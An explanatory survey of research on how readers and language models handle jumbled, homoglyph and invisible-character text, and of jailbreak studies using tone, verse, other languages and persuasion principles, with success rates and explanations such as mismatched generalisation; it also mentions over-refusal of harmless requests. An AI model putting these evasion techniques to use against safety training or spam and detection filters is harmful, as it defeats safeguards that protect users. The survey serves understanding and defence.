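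Some jumbled words are hard to read even with their first and last letters in place. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge gives the example "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery". With milder jumbling, people often don't notice the misspellings.

Wrong letters slow readers far more than misplaced ones. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which replacing inner letters with similar-looking ones ("pncblem") doubled reading time, and replacing them with dissimilar ones ("prkylem") tripled it. In *Single Word Reading in the Real World* (Mirault and Grainger, 2021), people in a driving simulation judged whether road signs showed real words and found "Hihgway" harder to reject than "Hifpway". Readers apparently identify the letters but keep only a rough record of their order.

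Larson, in *Rscheearch Shmecsearch*, argues against a popular alternative explanation, that people recognise a word by its overall shape. Jumbling changes the pattern of tall and low letters, so if jumbled words are still readable, shape can't matter much. Pelli and Tillman (2007), in *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading*, measured how much shape matters. They showed 11 people a murder mystery one word at a time and found the fastest rate at which each person still got 80% of the words right. The average was 401 words a minute for ordinary text. Alternating capital and small letters, which destroys word shape, reduced it to 339. Shuffling the order of the words, which removes the context, reduced it to 291, and replacing letters with similar ones reduced it to 135. Combining these changes showed that the contributions add up. On average, letters accounted for 62% of reading speed, context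 for 22% and word shape for 16%.

Context helps people identify even single letters. *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification* reports that people identified the V in "OVER" more accurately when the word appeared in "HE LOOKS OVER THERE" than in "THERE HE OVER LOOKS".

### How language models read jumbled words

Jumbling the inner letters of words removes little information from English text. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, looked for words that become indistinguishable when their inner letters can be in any order, such as "form" and "from". There are relatively few, and they tend to occur in such different contexts that the intended word is easy to identify. A version of BERT trained from scratch on jumbled text lost less performance than expected. An ordinary model therefore has difficulty with jumbled text mostly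 because it learned from different tokens.

Large models can overcome this. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), models had to restore sentences in which all the letters of every word were scrambled, including the first and last. GPT-4 reduced the edit distance to the original sentences by 96%, GPT-3.5 by 73%, and the open model Falcon-180B by only 13%. When the first and last letters stayed in place, Falcon reduced it by 88%, so those letters helped the model, as they help people.

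Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, examined how Llama models recover the meaning of scrambled words. They took words that are normally a single token, such as "relationship", and scrambled some of the inner letters, which usually splits the word into several tokens ("relatinioshp"). At each layer, they compared the vector for the last of these tokens with the vector for the intact word. The two were unrelated at the input but grew more alike from layer to layer. By the last layer they were nearly the same if a quarter of the inner letters had been scrambled, but had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 if all of them had. Hiding the rest of the sentence made little difference. Wei and colleagues conclude that these models depend mainly on a word's form, whereas people turn to context when the form isn't enough. But every word they tested had at least ten letters, so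 its form gave the models a lot of information.

A reader can recover "apples" from "appels" but can't tell that "21 apples" used to say 12, because neither the form of the altered number nor its context reveals the original. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested LLaDA, a language model that fills in a whole passage gradually instead of writing from left to right, on 400 school mathematics problems. LLaDA solved 37% of them when characters were randomly swapped. It solved 76.5% when the problems contained real human misspellings, which affected a similar share of the words but left the numerals intact.

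A model can also correct text it should have left alone. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) had vision-language models transcribe text containing scrambled words. The small model Qwen3.5-4B silently rewrote 27.4% of these words, and its error rate on the unaltered words around them rose to 6.3 times its usual level. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote none, and its error rate on the surrounding words rose to only 1.2 times its usual level.

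### Changes that hardly show on the screen

An attacker who replaces characters with look-alikes can change far more of a text before people have trouble reading it than one who jumbles letters. Eger and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the characters in English sentences with look-alikes and asked six people to type out the originals. The participants got at least 93% of the characters right in every condition. When the replacements differed only by an added accent, they restored 75% of the sentences perfectly, about as many as when they copied unaltered ones (72.5%). Numbers were the hardest to recover. The same kinds of change reduced the performance of language-processing systems of the time by up to 82%.

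Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, went further and used only changes that a reader would not see at all. They distinguish four kinds:

| Kind | What the stored text contains | Ordinary use of such characters |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Extra characters with no visible form | Controlling whether neighbouring letters join |
| Homoglyphs | Look-alikes, often from another alphabet | Writing in that alphabet |
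| Reorderings | Characters in a different order, with a code that makes the screen show the usual one | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English |
| Deletions | Extra characters, each followed by a code that erases it from the screen | Few in modern documents |

In one example, a reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the file contains the digits 4321 and a code that reverses them on screen. A translation system produced a French instruction to pay account 4321. In another example, Google Translate rendered "paypal" in Russian as "папа" ("dad") after a Cyrillic letter replaced one Latin "a".

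The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters. Boucher and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that chose where to put the changes based on the model's outputs. A single change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three were enough to make most models useless. The attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google as well as on open models. They also affected search engines. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same query with 250 invisible characters added returned none.

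### Spam filters, detectors and homework

Such attacks still work on phones. Salman and colleagues first checked which changes survive delivery as a text message. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on an Android phone and an iPhone, but the sending app corrupted the code needed for reordering. The table shows the percentage of spam messages that three filtering apps caught.

| Change | Mezo | SMS Shield | VeroSMS |
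|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 78.5 | 79.3 |
| Extra letter in a keyword | 62.7 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| Space inside a keyword | 47.3 | 51.4 | 54.8 |
| Invisible characters | 42.6 | 45.2 | 46.3 |
| Homoglyphs | 41.2 | 42.7 | 40.4 |

The two changes that a recipient can't see were the most effective. A space inside a word is easy to see but was almost as effective, perhaps because it also breaks up the word for the filter. How noticeable a change is to a person is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the software.

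The tokeniser may also matter. Of the open models that Salman and colleagues tested, one based on DistilBERT caught 91.3% of spam altered with invisible characters but only 31.9% of spam altered with homoglyphs. One based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with a different tokeniser, caught 17.6% in both cases.

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a RoBERTa-based detector of machine-written text. When homoglyphs replaced 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, the detector missed 13% of the samples. It missed 32% at a rate of 10% and 41% at 20%, and further replacements had no additional effect. Changing the wording was much less effective. After a language model had rewritten the texts three times to sound more human, the detector still caught 95%, and a search for helpful word swaps found none in 49 of 50 texts. However, at its usual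 setting the detector also labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written.

General-purpose chatbots handle altered text better. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop students from pasting homework into a chatbot. Plain homoglyphs did not stop ChatGPT and Gemini from answering a question, even when changes to nearly every character had made it hard for people to read. The researchers suspected that the chatbots had memorized the textbook questions. When they deleted the essential word "rational" from a question about rational and irrational numbers, the chatbots restored it without comment.

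The researchers therefore changed the questions as well as the characters. One question asked for a proof about the product of x and y. They changed x to 7x and replaced the 7 with a look-alike that chatbots did not recognise. ChatGPT ignored the 7 and proved the textbook version. The researchers report that a few such changes were enough for every question in their set, but they compared several chatbots on only a few questions. ChatGPT's error was also mild, because if x is a nonzero rational number then so is 7x, and its proof needs hardly any change to answer the new question. Still, the experiment suggests that a chatbot's repairs depend partly on which wording is likely, so they are least reliable where the text is unusual.

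### Normalising the characters, and what it breaks

The direct defence is to convert text to a standard form before the tokeniser receives it. One common Unicode conversion, NFKC, replaces variants of a character with the basic one, for example full-width letters with ordinary letters. But Latin and Cyrillic letters are different characters, so NFKC doesn't convert one to the other, and it made no difference to the homoglyph attack on Creanga and Dinu's detector. A table that replaced common look-alikes with Latin letters reduced the share of missed samples from 41% to 2%.

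Such a table damages text that really is in another alphabet. It would turn the Russian word for litter, "сор", into the English word "cop". A program can avoid most of this damage by replacing look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets, but then an attacker can write "cop" entirely in Cyrillic letters. The table's makers also have to decide which look-alikes to include. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) describes two lists published by the Unicode Consortium, one of characters that are meant to look the same and another of characters that people commonly confuse. Whether two characters on the second list look alike depends on the font.

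NFKC can damage legitimate text. It changes x² to x2, which is harmless in a spam filter but not in a mathematics question. Deleting invisible characters causes errors in Persian, where one of them keeps certain letters from joining, and splits some emoji into their components.

For reorderings and deletions, removing the control codes isn't enough. Without its code, the altered payment instruction still contains 4321, while the reader saw 1234. The program has to work out what the screen would show and pass that text to the model. Boucher and colleagues suggest doing this by drawing the text as an image and reading it back with character recognition. This takes more computation and introduces reading errors, and a vision-language model used to read the image might rewrite unusual words.

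Damage from normalisation matters less in a spam filter than in a translator. The filter can normalise a copy and deliver the original message unchanged, but a translator's output depends on the normalised text. Normalisation also doesn't correct ordinary misspellings, because they contain only standard characters. Salman and colleagues instead combined several detectors with different tokenisers and blocked a message if any of them flagged it. This caught more altered spam but also blocked more legitimate messages.

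### What readers make of swapped words

Attacks that swap whole words use ordinary characters, so normalisation doesn't affect them, but the new words may change the meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed 378 people short reviews of films and services, some altered by one of nine word-swap attacks. Every altered review had misled a classifier. Participants judged whether each review was positive or negative, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

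| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers judged it computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All attacks | 71.86% | 60.3% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.78% | 21.4% |

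When there are only two possible labels, a reader who rejects the original one agrees with the misled classifier. To that reader, the attack has turned a positive review into a negative one, or the reverse, and the classifier has labelled it correctly. Readers disagreed with the original label for 28% of altered reviews and 11% of unaltered ones, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points of the disagreement. For reviews altered by BAE and CLARE, readers chose the original label about as often as they would have by guessing. If BAE misled a classifier on 90 of 100 reviews, readers would still give the original label to only about 50 of the altered reviews.

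BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack take their replacements from a language model, which can suggest antonyms. TextFooler's adjusted embeddings seem to prevent many such errors.

Readers suspected that a computer had altered most of TextFooler's reviews too, so a text can keep its label and still look unnatural. Their suspicion depended more on clarity than on grammar. They judged 86.8% of the altered reviews with the least clear meaning to be computer-altered, but only 25.5% of the clearest. They were less suspicious of reviews where they saw grammatical errors (44.6%) than of those where they saw none (73.0%), perhaps because people expect mistakes in online reviews. One badly chosen word can reverse a review's meaning, and changing more words did not affect how often readers gave the original label, though it did make them more suspicious.

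The participants knew that some texts had been altered, which probably made them more suspicious than ordinary readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only English reviews of up to 50 words, and a single odd word might attract less attention in a longer text.

All nine attacks date from 2018 to 2021 and replace words one at a time. A current language model can rewrite a whole sentence, which should produce fewer awkward phrases, so the 60.3% figure may not apply to such attacks. Creanga and Dinu's experiment can't show whether it does, because they evaluated the rewritten texts only with software. A fair comparison would require asking readers the same two questions, since a fluent rewrite can change the meaning without making anyone suspicious.

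## Which properties of language make attacks on language models succeed

A text classifier can be accurate without using a text's meaning if certain words in its training data correlate with certain labels. An attacker who finds these words can use them on any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences of tokens that cause a chosen error when added to any text, which they called universal triggers. They used a gradient search like HotFlip's, but averaged the gradient over many texts.

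### Words that give the label away

The clearest case is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When Wallace and colleagues put the word "nobody" before the second sentence, one model labelled 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence did follow as contradictions. Another model's accuracy on such pairs fell from 90.88% to 0.50%, even though that model had not been used to find the word.

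The word works because of how the data came about. People wrote the second sentences to order, and when they needed a contradiction they often negated something. The researchers measured the link between a word w and a label y by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w, y) = log₂( p(y | w) / p(y) ),

which is zero if the word says nothing about the label. If a third of all pairs are contradictions but 90% of those containing a certain word are, the PMI is log₂(0.9/0.333) = 1.43. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradictions. The researchers then skipped the search and took words straight from the top of the ranking. Three of these, including "no" and "tv", each cut one model's accuracy on pairs that did follow to between 1% and 4%. Researchers call such accidental regularities dataset artefacts.

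Triggers worked much less well in the other direction, lowering accuracy on contradictions by 8 to 19 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models label a sentence as following from the first when the two share many words, which a fixed trigger can't ensure for every first sentence.

Artefacts explain less of the attacks' success in reading comprehension, where a model picks the answer to a question out of a paragraph. Triggers containing a false answer made one model pick that answer for nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions. But triggers built from the words that most often surround real answers worked barely better than the false answer alone. When the researchers cut every question down to its question word, the original triggers worked 96% to 100% of the time. The models apparently picked text of the right type, such as a name for "who", when the words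 around it suggested an answer.

Nobody has a comparable explanation for the trigger found for GPT-2, an early text generator. The trigger was six tokens of nonsense, and it led GPT-2 to produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models also learn which sequences of parts of speech go with which topics. In the paper's most extreme example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has a similar sequence.

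To test this under controlled conditions, they trained OLMo 2 models on about 21,600 statements of fact and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual pattern and 40% in a pattern from another kind of fact. In the usual pattern, accuracy was still 93% when key words were replaced with their opposites, but it fell to 13% when they were replaced with random words, so the Paris example is not typical.

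The evidence from models already in use is weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 69% to 36% when the instruction followed an unfamiliar pattern. But Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so part of the drop results from how they classified the patterns. They also could not confirm what GPT-4o had been trained on.

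They then gave 1,000 harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which refused 40% of them. Adding a sentence from a set of reasoning exercises, a kind of training example that contains no refusals, reduced the refusal rate to 2.5%. Adding a sentence from mathematics exercises raised it to 48% or 65%, depending on where the sentence was placed. When synonyms replaced the main words of the reasoning sentence but its grammar stayed the same, the model still refused 35.7% of requests, so the exact words seem to matter more than the grammar.

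### Why refusals cover some wordings better than others

The 2023 paper *Jailbroken* traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and be helpful as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples, most of them plainly worded, so it may understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered.

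Greater language ability can make a model easier to attack. Let c be the chance that the model recovers a request from its wording well enough to answer it, and r the chance that it refuses a request it has recovered. An attack then succeeds with probability c(1 − r). With invented numbers, a plain request with c = 1 and r = 0.98 succeeds 2% of the time, an unusual wording with c = 0.9 and r = 0.5 succeeds 45% of the time, and a heavily disguised request with c = 0.2 and r = 0.1 succeeds 18% of the time. If a better model raises c for the disguised request to 0.9 but its safety training leaves r at 0.1, the success rate rises to 81%.

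The limited wording of safety training also makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained on a single stock refusal sentence refused more of these requests than models trained on 15 different phrasings. Models trained only on the reasons for refusing, with no refusal sentence, refused the fewest.

Refusals also depend on content. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that current models sometimes refused. When the requests were rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them on all four attempts. The refusals evidently did not depend on the topic alone. The study had no control in which the requests were reworded but still asked for the same thing, so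 the new wording could account for some of the change.

### Tone and style

*Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) rewrote 512 harmful requests in eleven tones, from polite to threatening, and tested them on 16 models. Free rewrites by GPT-4.1 generally worked better than fixed phrases placed around the request. On the 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, these rewrites raised the success rate against Llama 3.3 70B from 10.5% to 63.0%, and against GPT-4o mini from 9.0% to 28.0%. The average over all 16 models rose from 10.4% to 36.1%.

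The effect of any one tone is much smaller. Panda and Rai report success rates by tone that range from 2.3% to 13.8% on HarmBench. The average, 7.4%, is slightly below the rate for the original wording. The figures for each model therefore probably count a request as successful if any of its eleven versions worked. For example, if eleven independent attempts each had a 4% chance of success, at least one would succeed 36% of the time.

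Tone may explain part of the increase, along with the number of attempts. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the styled requests again in a neutral tone, the average success rate fell to 11.0%, about what it was before the styling. If that figure also covers eleven versions of each request, tone had some effect, although the neutral versions may have been too similar to count as separate attempts.

Comparing tones avoids this difficulty. Curious, fearful and compassionate requests succeeded 12% to 14% of the time on HarmBench, while threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive ones succeeded less than 3% of the time. Panda and Rai suggest that models have learned to associate gentler tones with legitimate requests. Most of the models they tested date from 2024, and the success rate against the largest Qwen model was only 7.0% even with all the rewrites.

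### Verse

Verse had a larger effect, and the models tested were newer. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty hand-written poems in English and Italian succeeded 62% of the time on average, with one attempt per poem. The researchers also used a language model to turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse, and these succeeded about 43% of the time.

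The second result is more informative, because 20 chosen poems are weak evidence about verse in general, while each of the 1,200 requests could be compared with its prose original. The size of the effect is less clear, because the paper reports an increase over prose of up to 18-fold in one place and up to threefold in another.

Bisconti and colleagues think that metaphor, rhythm and unusual narrative together disrupt the pattern-matching on which safeguards rely. Their experiment can't separate the effects of these features, because they compared the poems with the original requests and not with prose rewrites of similar length. A prose rewrite with the same metaphors might succeed as often as a poem, and a longer prose request might succeed more often than a short one.

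### Language

Safety training in English does not fully carry over to other languages, but how much this helps an attacker depends on the method. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tried two published jailbreak methods on six models in ten languages. One puts the request into logical notation, and the other uses an adversarial prompt originally computed for GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to HarmBench requests for three of the models.

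| Model and method | English | Turkish | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o, logical notation | 61.0 | 54.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o, adversarial prompt | 15.0 | 5.0 | 82.0 | 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain request | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, adversarial prompt | 0.0 | 44.0 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain request | 11.5 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 |
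| Qwen2.5 7B, adversarial prompt | 99.0 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 58.0 |

A language that makes one model easier to attack may not do the same for another. On GPT-4o, the adversarial prompt succeeded more than five times as often in Bengali as in English, and in Turkish it did no better than a plain request. With logical notation, the model was about equally vulnerable in all three languages. On Claude Sonnet 4, the same adversarial prompt worked far better in Turkish than in Bengali.

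With plain requests, the open models were usually least safe in languages with little training data. Models tended to give more unsafe replies in languages where their general accuracy was low (a rank correlation of −0.70). Jailbreaks could reverse the order. English was the safest language overall for plain requests but the least safe for jailbreaks that used logical notation.

The results for Qwen fit the earlier calculation. Its refusals in Telugu were already weak, so the prompt had less to overcome, but Qwen may also have understood too little Telugu to give a harmful answer. Atil and colleagues did not count invalid replies as unsafe, so a model can look safe in a language it handles poorly.

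### Persuasion

Psychologists have long studied which principles of persuasion make people agree to requests. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven of them on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations for their preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk*. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance, and persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

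Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the test on three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) in 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant.

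| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert is asking) | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment (a smaller request came first) | 47% | 83% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour done) | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity (little time left) | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |

Schneier (2025), in *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, notes that the controls in the first study matched the persuasive prompts in length, tone and context. This is a strength compared with the work on tone and verse. But the match was looser for commitment, the principle with the largest effect. In the published examples from both studies, the control is only the request, while the persuasive version also includes an earlier question and the model's answer, so it supplies related material as well as a commitment.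 Without commitment, the average increase in the 2026 results falls from 16 points to about 12.

The controls' success rates also vary widely. In the 2026 study they range from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than the average effect of persuasion. For insults in the 2025 study, they range from 2% to 90%. The 2% comes from the control for unity, in which the user mentions feeling misunderstood. The bare request for an insult succeeded 19% of the time, so this control probably made the model less likely to comply, which would account for part of unity's apparent effect. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because the results depend on the wording of each one.

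Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that persuasion appears to have less effect on newer models. The researchers attribute this partly to a harder request, since the first study included requests for insults. That difference is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because persuasion increased GPT-4o mini's compliance about as much for restricted substances as for insults. In the figures Schneier quotes, compliance on restricted substances alone rose from 38.5% to 76.5%.

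### Whether models respond as people do

Meincke and colleagues call this susceptibility "parahuman". They suggest that models pick up social patterns from human text, where people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and that human raters then reward cooperative answers. They consider this the most plausible explanation but did not test it. A model that has just answered a smaller request of the same kind could also comply with a larger one simply because it continues the pattern of the conversation.

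One way to tell these explanations apart is to try a technique that should work on people for a specific social reason. Jordan did this with the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone refuses a large request and is then more likely to grant a smaller one. In the original 1975 field experiment, it raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%, although later reviews found a small average effect. Jordan tested nine models from three companies on 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about some kind of institution. The table shows how often five of the models answered.

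| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing a larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The technique raised compliance in four Anthropic models and lowered it in Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two models showed no significant change. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered direct requests about equally often, so a difference in baseline compliance can't explain why the technique moved them in opposite directions. None of the 5,400 replies mentioned a tactic, including those from the models that became less compliant.

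Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance on every model. The technique hurts on GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5, but it would have appeared to help if the harmless-question condition had been the baseline.

One result resembles human behaviour. All nine models complied with a request more often after refusing a larger version of it than after refusing an unrelated request, and the difference was significant on seven. Jordan suggests that a model may stay consistent with the reasons in its previous reply, and that a modest question can fall outside those reasons. This explanation doesn't require guilt or a sense of obligation. It would also fit the technique's lack of significant gain on refusals from public safety tests, where the smaller request usually asked for the same kind of forbidden material.

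Models also refuse more bluntly than people usually do. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 90% of model refusals were explicit, none contained a hedge, and only 3% began with an explanation. People use indirectness, hedges and opening explanations to avoid giving offence, so models may have no counterpart to the social discomfort that makes people give in. But developers also train the tone of refusals, so tone is weak evidence of what produced a refusal.

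In some tests, persuasion has broadly similar effects on models and people, but there is little evidence that the causes are similar. One persuasion technique, called door-in-the-face, is to make a large request that will probably be refused and then a smaller one. Psychologists still disagree about why this works on people, but they know some of the conditions for it, such as that the same person must usually make both requests. Changing who asks between the two requests to a model would test for a shared cause better than another comparison of success rates.

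### What counts as a success

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies count different things.

| Study | What counts as a success | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Panda and Rai | An unethical reply | GPT-4.1 |
| Bisconti and colleagues | Harmful detail, or just going along with the request | A majority of three open models |
| Atil and colleagues | An unsafe reply | GPT-4o |
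| Meincke and colleagues (2026) | Compliance, on a three-level scale | One language model |
| Jordan | A full answer | Two models from other companies, which must agree |

The verse study can count an attack as successful when the model merely agrees to help, whereas Jordan counts even a partly useful answer as a failure. Answers can also be complete but poor. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's performance on biology and other science questions by an average of 33.1%, but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 7.7%.

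The automated judges make mistakes that may depend on the property under study. In a check of 400 replies against human labels, GPT-4.1 missed unethical content in 6.0% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. The misses tended to involve rhetorical framing and subtle persuasion, which a change of tone might well encourage. In the language study, a standard measure of agreement on the labels was 0.86 for English but between 0.70 and 0.76 for seven of the other languages, and no Swahili speaker had yet checked the Swahili labels. All three judges in the verse study were among the 25 models under attack, although people who labelled 600 of the replies largely agreed with the judges.

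The choice of requests also affects the results. Meincke and colleagues picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, and Jordan kept questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. Borderline requests make an effect easier to measure, but the same wording may have no effect on a request that a model always refuses.

### Evidence from inside the model

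Researchers can examine the activations of open models to see whether a change of wording hides a request's meaning or only prevents the refusal. One common method subtracts a model's average activations on requests it answers from its average activations on requests it refuses. Adding the resulting direction to the activations makes the model refuse more. Work in 2024 suggested that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies eleven in Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Refusals rose in much the same way as each direction was strengthened, but the strength needed varied between directions.

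*Furina* (2026) finds that refusal-related activity weakens across many layers as a rewrite departs further from the original request. Weaker activity could still mean that the model no longer recognises the request as harmful. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) finds that, in an open model, refusal can depend on the grammatical form of a statement even when the model has recovered its full meaning. A causal test traced the missing refusals to a difference in internal activity. This directly supports mismatched generalisation, though the test covered only 13 cases.

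Jailbreaks also leave signs that software can detect. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) found that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts formed separate groups in the internal activity of several open models. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, the researchers then skipped the layers where these signs were strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and left the model's behaviour normal on 94% of ordinary prompts.

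They caution that a layer where the two groups separate does not necessarily cause the jailbreak. Some of the models they examined had never had safety training, so the separation in those models can't come from a failure to refuse. It may reflect the length and odd style of many jailbreak prompts. If so, a detector that relies on it could miss a harmful request written in ordinary language.
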